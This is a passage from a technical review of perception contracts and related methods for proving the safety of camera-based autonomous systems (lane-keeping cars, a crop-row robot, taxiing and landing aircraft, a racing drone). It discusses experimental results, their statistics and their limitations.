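| −2.0 | 0.13 | −0.90 | allows | 4.3 cm closer |

In the last row, the estimate is wrong by 0.9 m, but this only makes the car return to the centre faster. Unlike a ball of finite radius, the contract sets no limit on combined errors in this direction. But the contract is not the largest correct one, because it excludes the harmless estimate in the fourth row.

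### Forty regions of road

The experiments used the same simulated car, three road types and two lighting conditions as in 2022. Astorga and colleagues collected 24,144 pairs, with positions up to 1.2 m from the centre and headings up to 15°, and divided them into 40 regions of about 600 pairs each. They called a region safe if all its training pairs preserved the invariant and unsafe if some did not. In an unsafe region, the contract only had to include the harmless pairs.

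The invariant was V′ ≤ max(V, ρ), where V is the value of the Lyapunov function √(d² + ψ²) before the step and V′ is its value afterwards. With ρ = 0, V must never increase, which is the strict invariant that allowed no error at the lane centre in 2022. With ρ = 1.0, V may increase as long as it stays at or below 1.0, but if it is already above 1.0, it must not increase.

| Invariant and speed | Base features | Safe regions solved | Unsafe regions solved | Average rounds, safe / unsafe | Average time per region, safe / unsafe |
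|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 2.8 m/s | 2 | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 | 15.8 / 11.2 | 577 s / 378 s |
| Strict, 2.8 m/s | 4 | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 | 31.0 / 29.0 | 1,035 s / 962 s |
| Relaxed, 2.8 m/s | 2 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 5.7 / 10.5 | 72 s / 175 s |
| Relaxed, 2.8 m/s | 4 | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 8.3 / 11.4 | 97 s / 100 s |
| Relaxed, 2.5–3.0 m/s | 2 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 9.5 / 27.5 | 252 s / 664 s |
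| Relaxed, 2.5–3.0 m/s | 4 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 14.9 / 29.5 | 321 s / 872 s |

Overall, Perceptor found a contract in 209 of 240 attempts, or 87%. The trees were small, with averages below five paths and a maximum of 11. However, one region took 141 rounds.

For four features at a constant speed, the paper's results table gives 26 of 30 safe regions, but its text reports all 30. The table is probably right, because a later comparison gives 33 contracts for this setting, which matches the sum of 26 safe and 7 unsafe regions.

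At a constant speed of 2.8 m/s, Perceptor's search missed four contracts that must exist, assuming that the same 30 regions counted as safe in both settings. When the speed ranged from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, Perceptor found a contract for every safe region, and a contract that is correct at all speeds in that range is also correct at 2.8 m/s.

As with the barrier of 2022, the high success rate with the relaxed invariant comes partly from regions near the lane centre where any estimate is safe. Within 0.6 m of the centre and 15° of the road's direction, one step cannot raise V above 1.0, so the first proposal, which allows everything, is already correct. The printed contract covers a region 0.6 m wide and about 3° high, which suggests a grid of four positions by ten headings. If so, half of the 40 regions are like this, and their contracts give no information about LaneNet.

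In the other 20 regions, the car is more than 0.6 m from the centre. When it points away from the centre, LaneNet often fails and the controller steers the car off the road. Some of the training images show this, and Astorga and colleagues state that the system with this network is not safe. Perceptor can still learn a contract for the harmless pairs in such a region, but LaneNet is known to violate it, so the safety theorem doesn't apply to the car as a whole. The contract describes which estimates would have been good enough.

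As in 2022, the contracts cover headings only up to 15°, although the relaxed invariant lets a car at the lane centre point up to 1 radian (57°) away from the road's direction.

### The crop-row robot

The second system is based on CropFollow, which steers a small four-wheeled robot under the leaves of corn or soybean plants, where satellite positioning is unreliable. *Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural Robots* (2021), which introduced CropFollow, reports an average of 485 m between human interventions in field trials over about 25 km, compared with 286 m for a system that used a laser scanner. The perception module consists of ResNet-18 networks trained on field images in which people had marked the rows. On held-out images, the average error was about 2° in heading and 4% of the distance between the rows, but one error in twenty was larger than 4.7° or 10%.

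Astorga and colleagues reused the trained network, but their contracts are for a simulated robot with a simpler controller than the real one. The real robot combines the network's estimates with motion measurements in a Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy data, and plans its path with an optimising controller. The simulated robot uses a modified Stanley controller and drives at 0.2 m/s between rows 0.76 m apart.

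Safety requires the robot to stay within 0.38 m of the middle and within 30° of the row's direction, because at larger angles the camera faces the plants and the network fails. The distance limit is exactly half the gap between the rows, which leaves no room for the width of the robot. The Lyapunov function is

V = √((3d + 0.75ψ)² + (2ψ)²)

and the invariant has the same relaxed form as for the car, with ρ = 1.0. The robot starts within 0.228 m and 15°, where V is at most 1.02. If V never exceeds that value, the robot stays within 0.365 m and 29.4°, just inside both safety limits.

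The data consisted of 7,733 pairs from five simulated fields, including corn at three stages of growth, and gave 14 safe and 11 unsafe regions. Perceptor found contracts for all the safe regions with either set of features. In the unsafe regions, it succeeded in only 4 of 11 with two features but in all 11 with four, at an average of 1,110 s per region. This is probably because the same error can be harmless in one part of a region and harmful in another, and a contract must refer to the true position as well as the error to separate the two cases.

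In 13 of the 14 safe regions, the contract allowed every estimate, so even a network that returned random numbers would have satisfied it. With four features, Perceptor needed an average of 3.21 rounds per region, or 45 in total, and the hardest region took 32. The other 13 regions therefore took one round each, which means Gurobi accepted the first proposal. That proposal allows every estimate because a safe region has no negative examples at the start. The figures for two features lead to the same conclusion.

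### New images from the same simulator

A contract that fits its training data may still exclude much of what the perception module does later. To test this, Astorga and colleagues ran both systems in the simulator and recorded new pairs. They collected 800 traces of 20 seconds for the car, each with at least 400 pairs, and 400 traces of 10 seconds for the robot, each with over 200. They labelled each pair positive or negative according to whether it preserved the invariant, then compared the labels with the contracts.

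They call the resulting score "precision", but it is the share of all pairs that the contract classifies correctly, which is usually called accuracy. A pair is classified correctly if it is harmless and the contract allows it, or if it is harmful and the contract excludes it. Precision usually means the share of allowed pairs that are harmless.

| System and invariant | 2 features, safe regions | 2 features, unsafe regions | 4 features, safe regions | 4 features, unsafe regions |
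|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, strict | 90.44% | 90.72% | 91.58% | 53.58% |
| Car, relaxed | 99.91% | 79.59% | 99.89% | 88.57% |
| Crop robot, relaxed | 100.0% | 83.33% | 100.0% | 99.49% |

A correct contract never allows a harmful pair, so its only errors are harmless pairs that it excludes. The car's score of 53.58% therefore means that nearly half of the new pairs in those regions were harmless but excluded. With only two features, the score in the same setting was 90.72%. Four features offer more ways to separate the training pairs from the counterexamples, and the learner probably found some that depended on chance patterns in the training data.

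The score also doesn't measure how often the perception module conforms to the contract. A harmful estimate that the contract excludes raises the score, even though the module has then violated the contract and endangered the car. In the unsafe regions, where some estimates are harmful, the conformance rate could therefore be much lower than the score of 88.57%. In the safe regions of the relaxed experiments, the score and the conformance rate are probably close, but many of the contracts there allow every estimate.

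The score also can't be turned into a probability of staying on the road. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) argues that contract methods in general cannot quantify safety when the contract is not met. It instead models perception as a probability distribution over estimates for each state.

The traces improve on the uniform samples of 2022 because they contain the states that the moving car visits. But at 2.8 m/s the car moves only about 14 cm between successive images, so their errors are likely to be similar. The more than 320,000 pairs from the car therefore amount to far fewer independent tests. They also come from the simulator that produced the training images, so they can't reveal errors that its graphics never trigger. Astorga and colleagues propose larger experiments with continuous monitoring, field images, and synthetic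 images of rare or borderline events.

The gap between simulator and field is especially large for the crop robot. CropFollow's developers trained its network on real images because they considered it infeasible to build a simulator for the task. *Demonstrating CropFollow++* (Sivakumar, Gasparino and colleagues, 2024) reports 33 collisions for CropFollow and 13 for its successor over about 1.9 km in late-season fields where leaves often blocked the camera. A simulated score of 100% in the safe regions is little evidence of how the robot would perform in such conditions.

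Some failures don't fit the form of a contract. *LeCropFollow* (Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the autonomy failures in earlier field work came from irregular features such as gaps in the planting. Where a row is missing, the distance to it has no clear true value, so there is nothing to compare the estimate with. The paper's system passes the network's full map of likely row positions to a learned planner, without first reducing it to a distance and an angle. In planting gaps, it had 2.4 times fewer failures than a method based on single points, but it has no explicit estimate for this kind of contract to constrain.

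### Decision trees compared with the 2022 balls

Astorga and colleagues ran the 2022 tool of Hsieh and colleagues on the same car, with the relaxed invariant and a constant speed of 2.8 m/s. It took 5.3 seconds per region, compared with 94 to 98 seconds for Perceptor, and returned a result for all 40 regions.

| | Trees, 2 features | Trees, 4 features | Balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a result | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
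| Positive training pairs included, safe regions | 100.0% | 99.98% | 94.68% |
| Positive training pairs included, unsafe regions | 100.0% | 100.0% | 50.94% |
| New pairs classified correctly, safe regions | 99.90% | 99.89% | 96.44% |
| New pairs classified correctly, unsafe regions | 96.40% | 96.61% | 56.83% |

In the unsafe regions, the balls included on average about half of the positive training pairs, and in the worst region they included none. Where many estimates are harmful, the centre of the ball may be harmful too, which leaves the ball empty. A tree can exclude the harmful estimates and still include harmless ones on several sides of them.

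Perceptor rejects any tree that misses a positive example, so the trees' 100% is not really an experimental finding. Astorga and colleagues attribute the missing 0.02% to numerical errors in the labels. The new pairs are a fairer test because neither method had used them, and the trees kept most of their lead on them. These pairs came from a uniform sample of positions and headings, which may explain why the trees did better in the unsafe regions than on the driving traces.

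The size of the lead is uncertain for two reasons. The averages for the trees presumably leave out the regions where Perceptor found no contract, and these may well be the hardest. The two methods may also have been trained on different images. Astorga and colleagues say they fitted the balls to a single road scenario and tested on three, but the times they give for the trees exactly match the averages from the main experiment, whose training images showed all three road types.

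### The misread three-lane road

Checking estimates against a contract can reveal a danger before the car reaches it. Astorga and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated three-lane road. The car is in the rightmost lane, close to the middle lane and pointing towards it, so it should steer right. But LaneNet detects only two lanes, and the perception module places the car in the left one, so the controller keeps the car on its current heading.

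At a low speed, the car moves so little in one step that the invariant still holds, so a monitor that only checks the invariant would report no problem. At a higher speed, the same estimate breaks the invariant. A contract that covers both speeds has to exclude the pair, so a monitor that checks the contract raises an alarm even at the low speed.

This advantage holds only for variations that the model includes. Contracts learned at a constant 2.8 m/s carry no guarantee for other speeds. Astorga and colleagues mention wet roads as another use, but their car model does not include skidding. Evaluating a contract takes about 0.003 seconds, fast enough to do for every image.

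Astorga and colleagues intend the monitor for special test environments because it needs the ground truth for every comparison. A car that knew its true position on an ordinary road could steer by that position and ignore the network. Mitra and colleagues later described contracts as "limited for online or runtime monitoring" for this reason, and pointed to work on methods for inferring from an estimate which true states the contract would permit. On a test track, the three-lane example shows that engineers can drive slowly and still find estimates that would be dangerous at speed.

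## Aircraft taxiing: the errors a system tolerates, derived without the network

Astorga and colleagues started from a network's estimates and used the invariant to limit how far a contract could generalise from them. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) began without the network. They computed which sequences of estimates an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway can tolerate, using no images, and then tested the network against the result.

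The result, called the weakest assumption, is a condition on perception that holds exactly when the whole system is safe, so any other condition that guarantees safety is at least as strict. It resembles the largest correct contract for the one-dimensional car, but doesn't require choosing an invariant first. The computation needs only a model of the controller and the aircraft, and a definition of failure.

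### The taxiing model

The aircraft is part of an experimental Boeing system. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to the line. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centreline or points more than 35° away from it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the taxiway into three strips. The centre strip extends 2.7 m to either side of the centreline, and the left and right strips cover the rest. They also distinguish three headings: left, straight (within about 11.7° of the line) and right. This gives nine combinations for the true state and nine for the estimate. The controller chooses one of three commands:

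| Estimated strip | Estimated heading left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The controller code printed in the paper seems to contain a slip in its first line, but the generated assumption matches this table.

A turn changes the heading by one level, and the aircraft then moves one strip in the direction it now points, or stays in its strip if it points straight. The model is coarse, since a single command can take the aircraft from the middle of the taxiway to one side. The aircraft starts in the centre strip, pointing straight. With perfect perception it continues straight, so the model has no failures.

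### Building the assumption

The algorithm works on automata, which are machines with a finite number of states that move from one state to another with each event. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Combine the controller and the aircraft into one automaton. Let the estimate take any value in any state, and send all failures to a single error state.
2. Hide internal events such as commands. If the system can get from some state to the error state without another estimate, treat that state as an error too.
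3. Merge the states that the same sequence of visible events can lead to. If one of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
4. Remove the error state and all transitions into it. The remaining sequences are the ones that keep the aircraft safe.

The user decides which events stay visible. If these include both the ground truth and the estimates, the resulting assumption can be turned into a perception contract, which lists the allowed estimates for each true state. Engineers can check this contract on labelled images. If only the estimates are visible, the assumption can serve as a monitor during operation. Perceptor's contracts cannot do this because they need the ground truth. However, hiding events can only make the assumption stricter, and sometimes it then allows no sequence of estimates.

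### One wrong estimate, then a second

Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre strip, pointing straight, and the network gets the heading right but wrongly places the aircraft in the left strip. The controller turns right, and the aircraft ends the step in the right strip, pointing right. If the next three estimates are correct, the controller turns left twice and then right, which returns the aircraft to the centre strip, pointing straight.

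If the network instead repeats its mistake, the controller turns right again and the aircraft exceeds the 35° limit. The assumption therefore allows the estimate "left strip, straight" in the first step but not in the second. After the first mistake, it allows only the three estimates that produce a left turn. Even "centre strip, straight", the correct estimate one step earlier, would now send the aircraft off the taxiway.

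A monitor can distinguish these steps without ground truth because the model is deterministic. The start is fixed, each estimate determines a command, and each command determines the next state. The monitor can therefore track the aircraft's true state by dead reckoning. On a real taxiway, wind and tyre slip would soon make the tracked state wrong.

The assumption becomes much stricter if the aircraft's starting position is uncertain. Suppose it could start in any of the three strips, pointing straight. Turning left from the left strip or right from the right strip would cause a failure, so the assumption would allow only estimates that make the aircraft go straight. Even a perfect network would violate it by correctly placing the aircraft in the left strip.

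Some systems can also reach states in which no action is safe. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls similar states "stuck", and its safety proof has to assume that the agent never reaches one. In the taxiing model, the aircraft has at least one safe command in every state it can reach.

### Size and computing time

Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the computation with narrower strips, keeping only the estimates visible:

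| Strips | States in the aircraft and controller model | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

For a taxiway divided into n strips, the assumption always has 3n − 2 states, which is the number of combinations of strip and heading that the aircraft can reach. It can't be in the leftmost strip pointing right, or in the rightmost strip pointing left, because it would have had to come from outside the taxiway.

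The assumption thus grows slowly as the strips get narrower, but the computing time grows faster, by a factor of 28 between 51 and 101 strips. Adding another quantity, such as speed, would multiply the number of combinations. To limit this growth, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping estimates that have the same effect on the controller.

### How TaxiNet fared

To test the network, they used its error rates on 11,108 images from Boeing. When the aircraft pointed straight, for example, TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 67.5% of images and as left in 30.4%. The percentages below follow from the published rates if, as in their model, errors in position and heading are independent:

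| True state | Safe commands | Estimate exactly right | Estimate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre strip, straight | all | 64.9% | 100% |
| Centre strip, left | straight, right | 92.1% | 99.8% |
| Centre strip, right | straight, left | 49.6% | 89.6% |
| Left strip, straight | straight, right | 21.5% | 98.6% |
| Left strip, left | right | 30.5% | 97.1% |
| Right strip, straight | straight, left | 40.6% | 87.9% |
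| Right strip, right | left | 31.1% | 74.3% |

Most of TaxiNet's errors are harmless in this model. When the aircraft is in the left strip and points straight, for example, only about one in five of TaxiNet's estimates is exactly right, but nearly all of them are allowed. The worst case is an aircraft in the right strip that points right, where one estimate in four causes a failure. TaxiNet often brings the aircraft there, since 29% of its estimates at the start lead to a right turn. The weakest assumption allows this first error because correct estimates afterward could still prevent a failure, even if TaxiNet is unlikely to provide them.

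If we follow the rates from state to state, TaxiNet has a 7.7% probability of violating the assumption within two estimates and about a 49% probability within ten. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that this probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The monitor keeps the modelled aircraft safe by aborting the run when a violation occurs, so with this network it would abort about half of all runs within ten estimates.

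### Replacing the network with its error rates

The error rates come from a companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), which estimates the probability of failure. The study replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. For each true state, the table lists the fraction of test images from that state that produce each estimate. Together with the controller and the aircraft, the table forms a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The program PRISM then calculates the probability of failure within a given number of steps. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the table only has to list its possible outputs.

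This study used five strips, each 3.2 m wide. TaxiNet identified the correct strip in 62.4% of images and the correct heading in 70.0%. It identified the correct strip in 84% of images taken from the centre but only 25% of those from the far left, probably because it was trained mainly on runs along the centreline.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that rejects images when the activity inside the network suggests an error. It rejected 17.9% of the images. On the rest, accuracy rose to 65.8% for the strip and 76% for the heading, and the calculated probability of failure fell. After a rejection the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. If the images were independent, the chance of ten rejections in a row would be about three in 100 million. But images taken moments apart in the same glare are likely to be rejected together.

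The whole analysis assumes that errors are independent across steps, because the Markov chain draws a new one at random each time. This matters because the danger in the taxiing example came from repeating an error. Mitra and colleagues note that many verification methods treat each image separately, and list models of perception over time as future work.

The table can also understate rare errors. None of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left led to the estimate "right", so the table gives this error a probability of zero. If its true rate were 0.14%, a sample of this size would miss it about one time in twenty. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to allow for sampling error, but left out errors that never occurred in the sample. In one three-step test, including such errors barely changed the interval. Even with these errors left out, the interval calculation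 could not get beyond four steps within two hours, whereas PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps without intervals.

### Bright and dark taxiways

A single table of error rates also averages over different conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues) divided the Boeing images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones.

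They split a journey into scenarios, each with one lighting condition and a length of 20 steps. For each scenario they calculate a matrix A and a vector b. A contains the probabilities of getting from each safe state at the start to each safe state at the end, and b contains the probability of failing on the way from each starting state. Two scenarios in a row then have

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

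The second formula adds the probability of failing in the first scenario to the probability of surviving it and failing in the second. The results below are for an aircraft that starts in the centre strip, pointing straight, with a probability of at least 90%:

| Lighting | Highest probability of failure in 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
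| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Random mixture in every step | 30.7% |

The random mixture corresponds to the earlier method with a single table. Its result is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one.

An invariant can still bound the probability of failure when the order of the scenarios isn't known in advance. Here the invariant is a condition on the probabilities of the aircraft's states. If every scenario preserves this condition and fails with probability at most ε whenever the condition holds, the probability of a failure within k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. Watson and colleagues proved this with ε = 1% for bright scenarios alone. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε was 30.6%, so the bound exceeds 50% after two scenarios and reaches 84% after five.

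The same method can show which conditions to exclude from the operational design domain. For a simulated model racing car with a laser scanner, ε was 74% on tracks with any combination of turns, but 13% on tracks without left turns.

Watson and colleagues advise taking the probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models are so simplified. Estimates based on the Boeing images also differ enough to warrant caution. The probability of failure was about 49% after ten steps with three strips, but it is 30.7% after 40 steps with the random mixture above, which uses five strips and joint error rates for position and heading.

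### The worst error at every moment

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, let an adversary choose the estimation error at every moment, limited only by a bound on the error's size, so they need no assumptions about how often errors occur or whether they repeat. Their simulated aircraft moves continuously at 5 m/s, and a network estimates its position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m from the centreline within 20 seconds.

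The method gives each state x and time t a value V, the smallest distance from the edge that the adversary can force from then on. For short time steps Δt, the calculation runs backwards from the end:

V(x, t) = min( distance from the edge at x, min over all errors e of V(next state with e, t + Δt) )

The aircraft is safe wherever V is positive. On a grid of about a million states, a graphics processor took at most two seconds for each bound.

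Lin and colleagues set the bounds to cover a chosen share of the errors on test images. They could prove the aircraft safe for bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, their original controller was no longer safe, but other settings of its two gains were. With some unsafe settings, the controller reacted too strongly to the estimated position and overcorrected. With others, it relied so heavily on the estimated heading that the aircraft drifted off the runway while it appeared aligned.

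In effect, this proves the correctness of the simplest kind of perception contract, a fixed bound on the error, but does not establish conformance. If the camera delivered ten images per second, a 20-second run would average 0.6 errors outside the bound. Many of these would probably do no harm, because the proof allows for the worst permitted error at every other moment.

Random tests are a poor substitute for such an adversary. In a second example, a rover steers around obstacles. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each state on the grid, with random errors, but the runs missed many states from which the worst errors would cause a collision.

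### Starting from the system or from the network

The weakest assumption does not depend on a network, so it stays valid when engineers retrain TaxiNet, and they only have to test the new version against it. Mitra and colleagues consider it an open question how to carry proofs over from one version of a network to the next. The weakest assumption resolves this question for the correctness of the contract. A contract learned by Perceptor also remains correct after retraining, but its shape reflects the old network's errors, so the new network may violate it by making different errors that are just as harmless.

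A learned contract has the advantage of describing the network in use. The weakest assumption allows every estimate when the aircraft is in the centre strip and pointing straight, so we learn nothing from it about TaxiNet's behaviour there. But a contract learned from bright images could be far too narrow for the same network in the dark.

Perceptor works with continuous positions, while the taxiing analysis needs a finite model. Păsăreanu and colleagues expect to extend the analysis to systems that combine discrete and continuous behaviour. They also propose, as future work, training networks to produce any allowed estimate, rather than requiring the exact value as ordinary training does. Their industry partner was already using the lists of allowed estimates to help write requirements for its network.

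## Aircraft landing and drone racing: finding the conditions under which a contract holds

TaxiNet was far more accurate on bright taxiways than on dark ones. A contract that covers both has to allow the larger errors that occur in the dark, and it may then be too loose for any proof of safety. Engineers can improve the network or restrict the conditions in which the system operates. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure for finding how far to restrict them. It starts with a wide range of environment parameters, learns a contract for that range and tries to prove the system safe. If the proof fails, it shrinks the range and tries again. The range for which the proof succeeds becomes the operational design domain.

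In 2023, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign turned this into an algorithm called DaRePC, for data- and requirement-guided refinement of perception contracts. They tried it on an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that races through gates. Their model of the aircraft has a state of six numbers and their model of the drone has twelve, compared with three for the lane-keeping car.

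### Fitting a contract to a chosen share of the errors

The contract again assigns each ground truth x a ball of permitted estimates, with centre c(x) and radius r(x). In the 2022 lane-keeping work, the images determined the centre and the invariant determined the radius, so every ball was harmless and the only uncertainty was what share of the estimates the balls would contain. DaRePC determines both the centre and the radius from the images. The user chooses in advance what share of the estimates the balls should contain, and the algorithm then checks whether balls of that size are harmless.

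The user chooses a target conformance p, a margin ε and an accepted risk δ. Learning a contract takes three steps:

1. Draw n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) random combinations of state and environment parameters, render an image for each, and run the perception module on it.
2. Fit c(x) to the estimates by regression.
3. Calculate how far each estimate is from c(x), and fit r(x) by quantile regression so that a share p + ε of these distances are no larger than r(x).

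The formula for n comes from Hoeffding's inequality, with ε as the margin between the share in the sample and the true share.

Quantile regression fits a curve so that a chosen percentage of the points lie below it, whereas ordinary regression fits one through the middle of the points. For 91%, the penalty per unit of distance is 0.91 for points above the curve and 0.09 for points below it, so raising the curve reduces the total penalty until only 9% of the points remain above. Because the radius depends on the state, the contract can allow larger errors far from the runway, where the runway appears only a few pixels wide, than just before touchdown.

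### Splitting the starting states and shrinking the environment

DaRePC also needs a set of starting states, a safety requirement and a nominal environment. The requirement specifies where the aircraft or drone may be at each moment. The nominal environment is a condition, such as clear daylight, in which the system works from at least one of the starting states.

The algorithm checks the requirement by reachability analysis. For each moment, this calculates a region that contains every state the system could have reached if the controller might receive any estimate from the ball at every step. Together, the regions form a tube around all the possible flights. There are three possible results:

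- If the tube stays within the requirement, these starting states are safe under the current contract.
- If part of the tube leaves the requirement, the algorithm splits the starting states into two groups, removes some environment parameters, learns a new contract for the rest and checks both groups.
- If the whole tube lies outside the requirement at some moment, the algorithm stops and reports the starting states and the remaining environment parameters as a counterexample.

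Removing environments helps because the worst errors usually come from a few of them. In the experiments, the algorithm removed parameters for which the estimates were far from the truth. The remaining errors were smaller, which reduced the radius and narrowed the tube. Splitting the starting states also narrows the tube and can separate a bad starting position from good ones.

The published algorithm doesn't recheck a group of starting states once it has passed, even though later rounds replace the contract. The claim that the final contract is safe for all the starting states therefore relies on later contracts never allowing anything that earlier ones excluded. This held on the landing system when the researchers learned contracts from 80,000 samples, from the 71,215 left after three rounds of shrinking, and from the 62,638 left after six. Each contract lay inside the one before. Regression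 doesn't guarantee this, because the centre of a ball can shift when data are removed, but checking all the groups again at the end would settle whether the final contract is safe for them.

The researchers also proved that the algorithm always ends with either a safe set of conditions or a genuine counterexample. The proof assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract, and that the contract approaches the network's actual output as the environment shrinks to the nominal one. It also excludes borderline systems, in which an arbitrarily small change would make a safe flight unsafe.

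### Landing by camera

The simulated aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m, and descends at an angle of 3° and a speed of 10 m/s. Its state consists of three position coordinates, heading, pitch and speed, and the perception module estimates all of these except speed. First, a U-Net, a neural network that labels individual pixels, finds key points on the runway. A geometric routine then calculates where the camera is from the points' known real positions and where they appear in the image.

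The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes around the approach path that get smaller towards the runway. If it leaves its box, it has to break off the landing. The environment has two parameters: the ambient light intensity, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.2, and the sun's angle relative to the runway, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (−6° to 34°). The nominal environment has an intensity of 1.0 and an angle of 0.

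For a target conformance of 90%, a margin of 1% and a risk of 0.1%, the formula requires about 34,500 samples, and the researchers used 40,000. After 12 rounds of refinement, DaRePC found a set of lighting conditions and a contract under which the tube stays inside the boxes. The contract contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates.

The result applies to a small set of starting states. The aircraft has to enter a box 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, with a heading within 0.06° of the runway's direction and a speed within 0.01 m/s of the planned one. The algorithm returned a counterexample for a second set of starting positions, 30 m long and 40 m high, after five splits and eight rounds of shrinking. All 30 simulated flights from the reported states and conditions violated the requirement. Shrinking never removes the nominal environment, so better light would not have prevented these violations.

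The map of safe lighting conditions showed that the perception module did badly when the ambient light was below about 0.6 or above 1.15. Surprisingly, it also failed near the nominal brightness, between 0.95 and 1.1, when the sun's angle was between 0.25 and 0.4 radians (14° to 23°), because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angles, however, the module worked reliably with an ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the weak light.

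Varying one parameter at a time from the nominal environment would have missed at least one of these regions. For example, lowering the ambient light with the sun angle at 0 would suggest that dim conditions are always bad. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle can't describe the safe set either, because whether a sun angle is acceptable depends on the brightness.

### What the simulated landings add

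The researchers then simulated 30 landings with random starting states and lighting from the safe set, and all met the requirement. Eight of ten landings in lighting conditions that DaRePC had removed violated the requirement. The other two met it. DaRePC keeps only the conditions for which it can complete a proof, so it also discards some harmless ones.

Thirty successes out of 30 are compatible with a fairly high failure rate. Even if one landing in eleven failed, 30 landings in a row would succeed about 6% of the time. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how safe landings inside the safe set are. They do support the map of conditions, because landings succeeded much more often inside the set than outside it.

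One of the 30 safe landings left the calculated tube. If the model of the dynamics is right, that can only happen when an estimate falls outside the contract. The 30 landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 29,590 (98.6%) satisfied the contract and 410 did not, an average of 14 per landing. The landings were still safe, presumably because a single bad estimate hardly moves the aircraft.

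### Racing through gates

The drone is a custom-built quadrotor that follows a path through a series of gates in a laboratory. The simulator uses a neural radiance field, a network that learns a scene from photographs and can render it from new positions. The researchers varied the fog and the ambient light, with clear air and full brightness as the nominal environment. The drone had to stay inside a pipe-shaped region through the gates.

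The twelve state variables are the drone's position, its orientation and the rates at which these change. The perception module estimates the position and heading with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about where the drone is, moves each one forward using the dynamics model, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest image.

A particle filter doesn't quite suit this kind of contract, which assigns a set of estimates to each state as if the estimate depended only on the state and the environment. The filter's output also depends on earlier images, and it tends to improve during a flight and worsen in sharp turns. The researchers therefore sampled along the planned path, so that the filter's history would resemble that of a real flight. The contract describes the filter on this path, so a different path through the same gates would need new samples.

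| | Landing | Drone race |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Estimated quantities | 5 | 4 |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the sample used for fitting | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in new simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights inside the set found | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights outside it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

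The safe set for the drone was roughly a ball around the nominal environment, without the gaps found in the landing case. All 20 flights in environments inside the set stayed in the tube, and 19 of 20 in environments outside it violated the requirement, so the boundary DaRePC found seems to separate safe conditions from unsafe ones.

The target of 70% is harder to accept. The researchers chose it because the drone's perception is highly sensitive to its surroundings. A higher target would have meant larger balls and a wider tube, which might have left no conditions that could be proved safe. Lowering the target conformance makes the proof easier but its assumption less realistic. At 70%, the contract excludes more than a quarter of the sampled estimates. In the 20 flights, only 6.4% of the estimates fell outside the contract, but the proof does not cover a flight with even one such estimate.

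### Lyapunov perception contracts

The 2025 successor replaces the requirement at each moment with stability, meaning that the aircraft approaches its planned path and stays close to it. Li and colleagues call a contract M a Lyapunov perception contract for a set of environments E and a target set X* if it meets two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state x and every environment e in E, the estimate lies in M(x).
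- Correctness: outside X*, a Lyapunov function V decreases whichever estimate from M(x) the controller receives.

In continuous time, V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x, y), where f gives the aircraft's motion in state x when the controller acts on the estimate y. The correctness condition requires

∇V(x)·f(x, y) ≤ −W(x) for every y in M(x)

where W is positive outside the target set. Li and colleagues show that their definition includes the invariant-based contracts for lane keeping as a special case. The target set solves the problem that V can't decrease at the target itself when estimates contain errors, for which the lane-keeping work needed a barrier.

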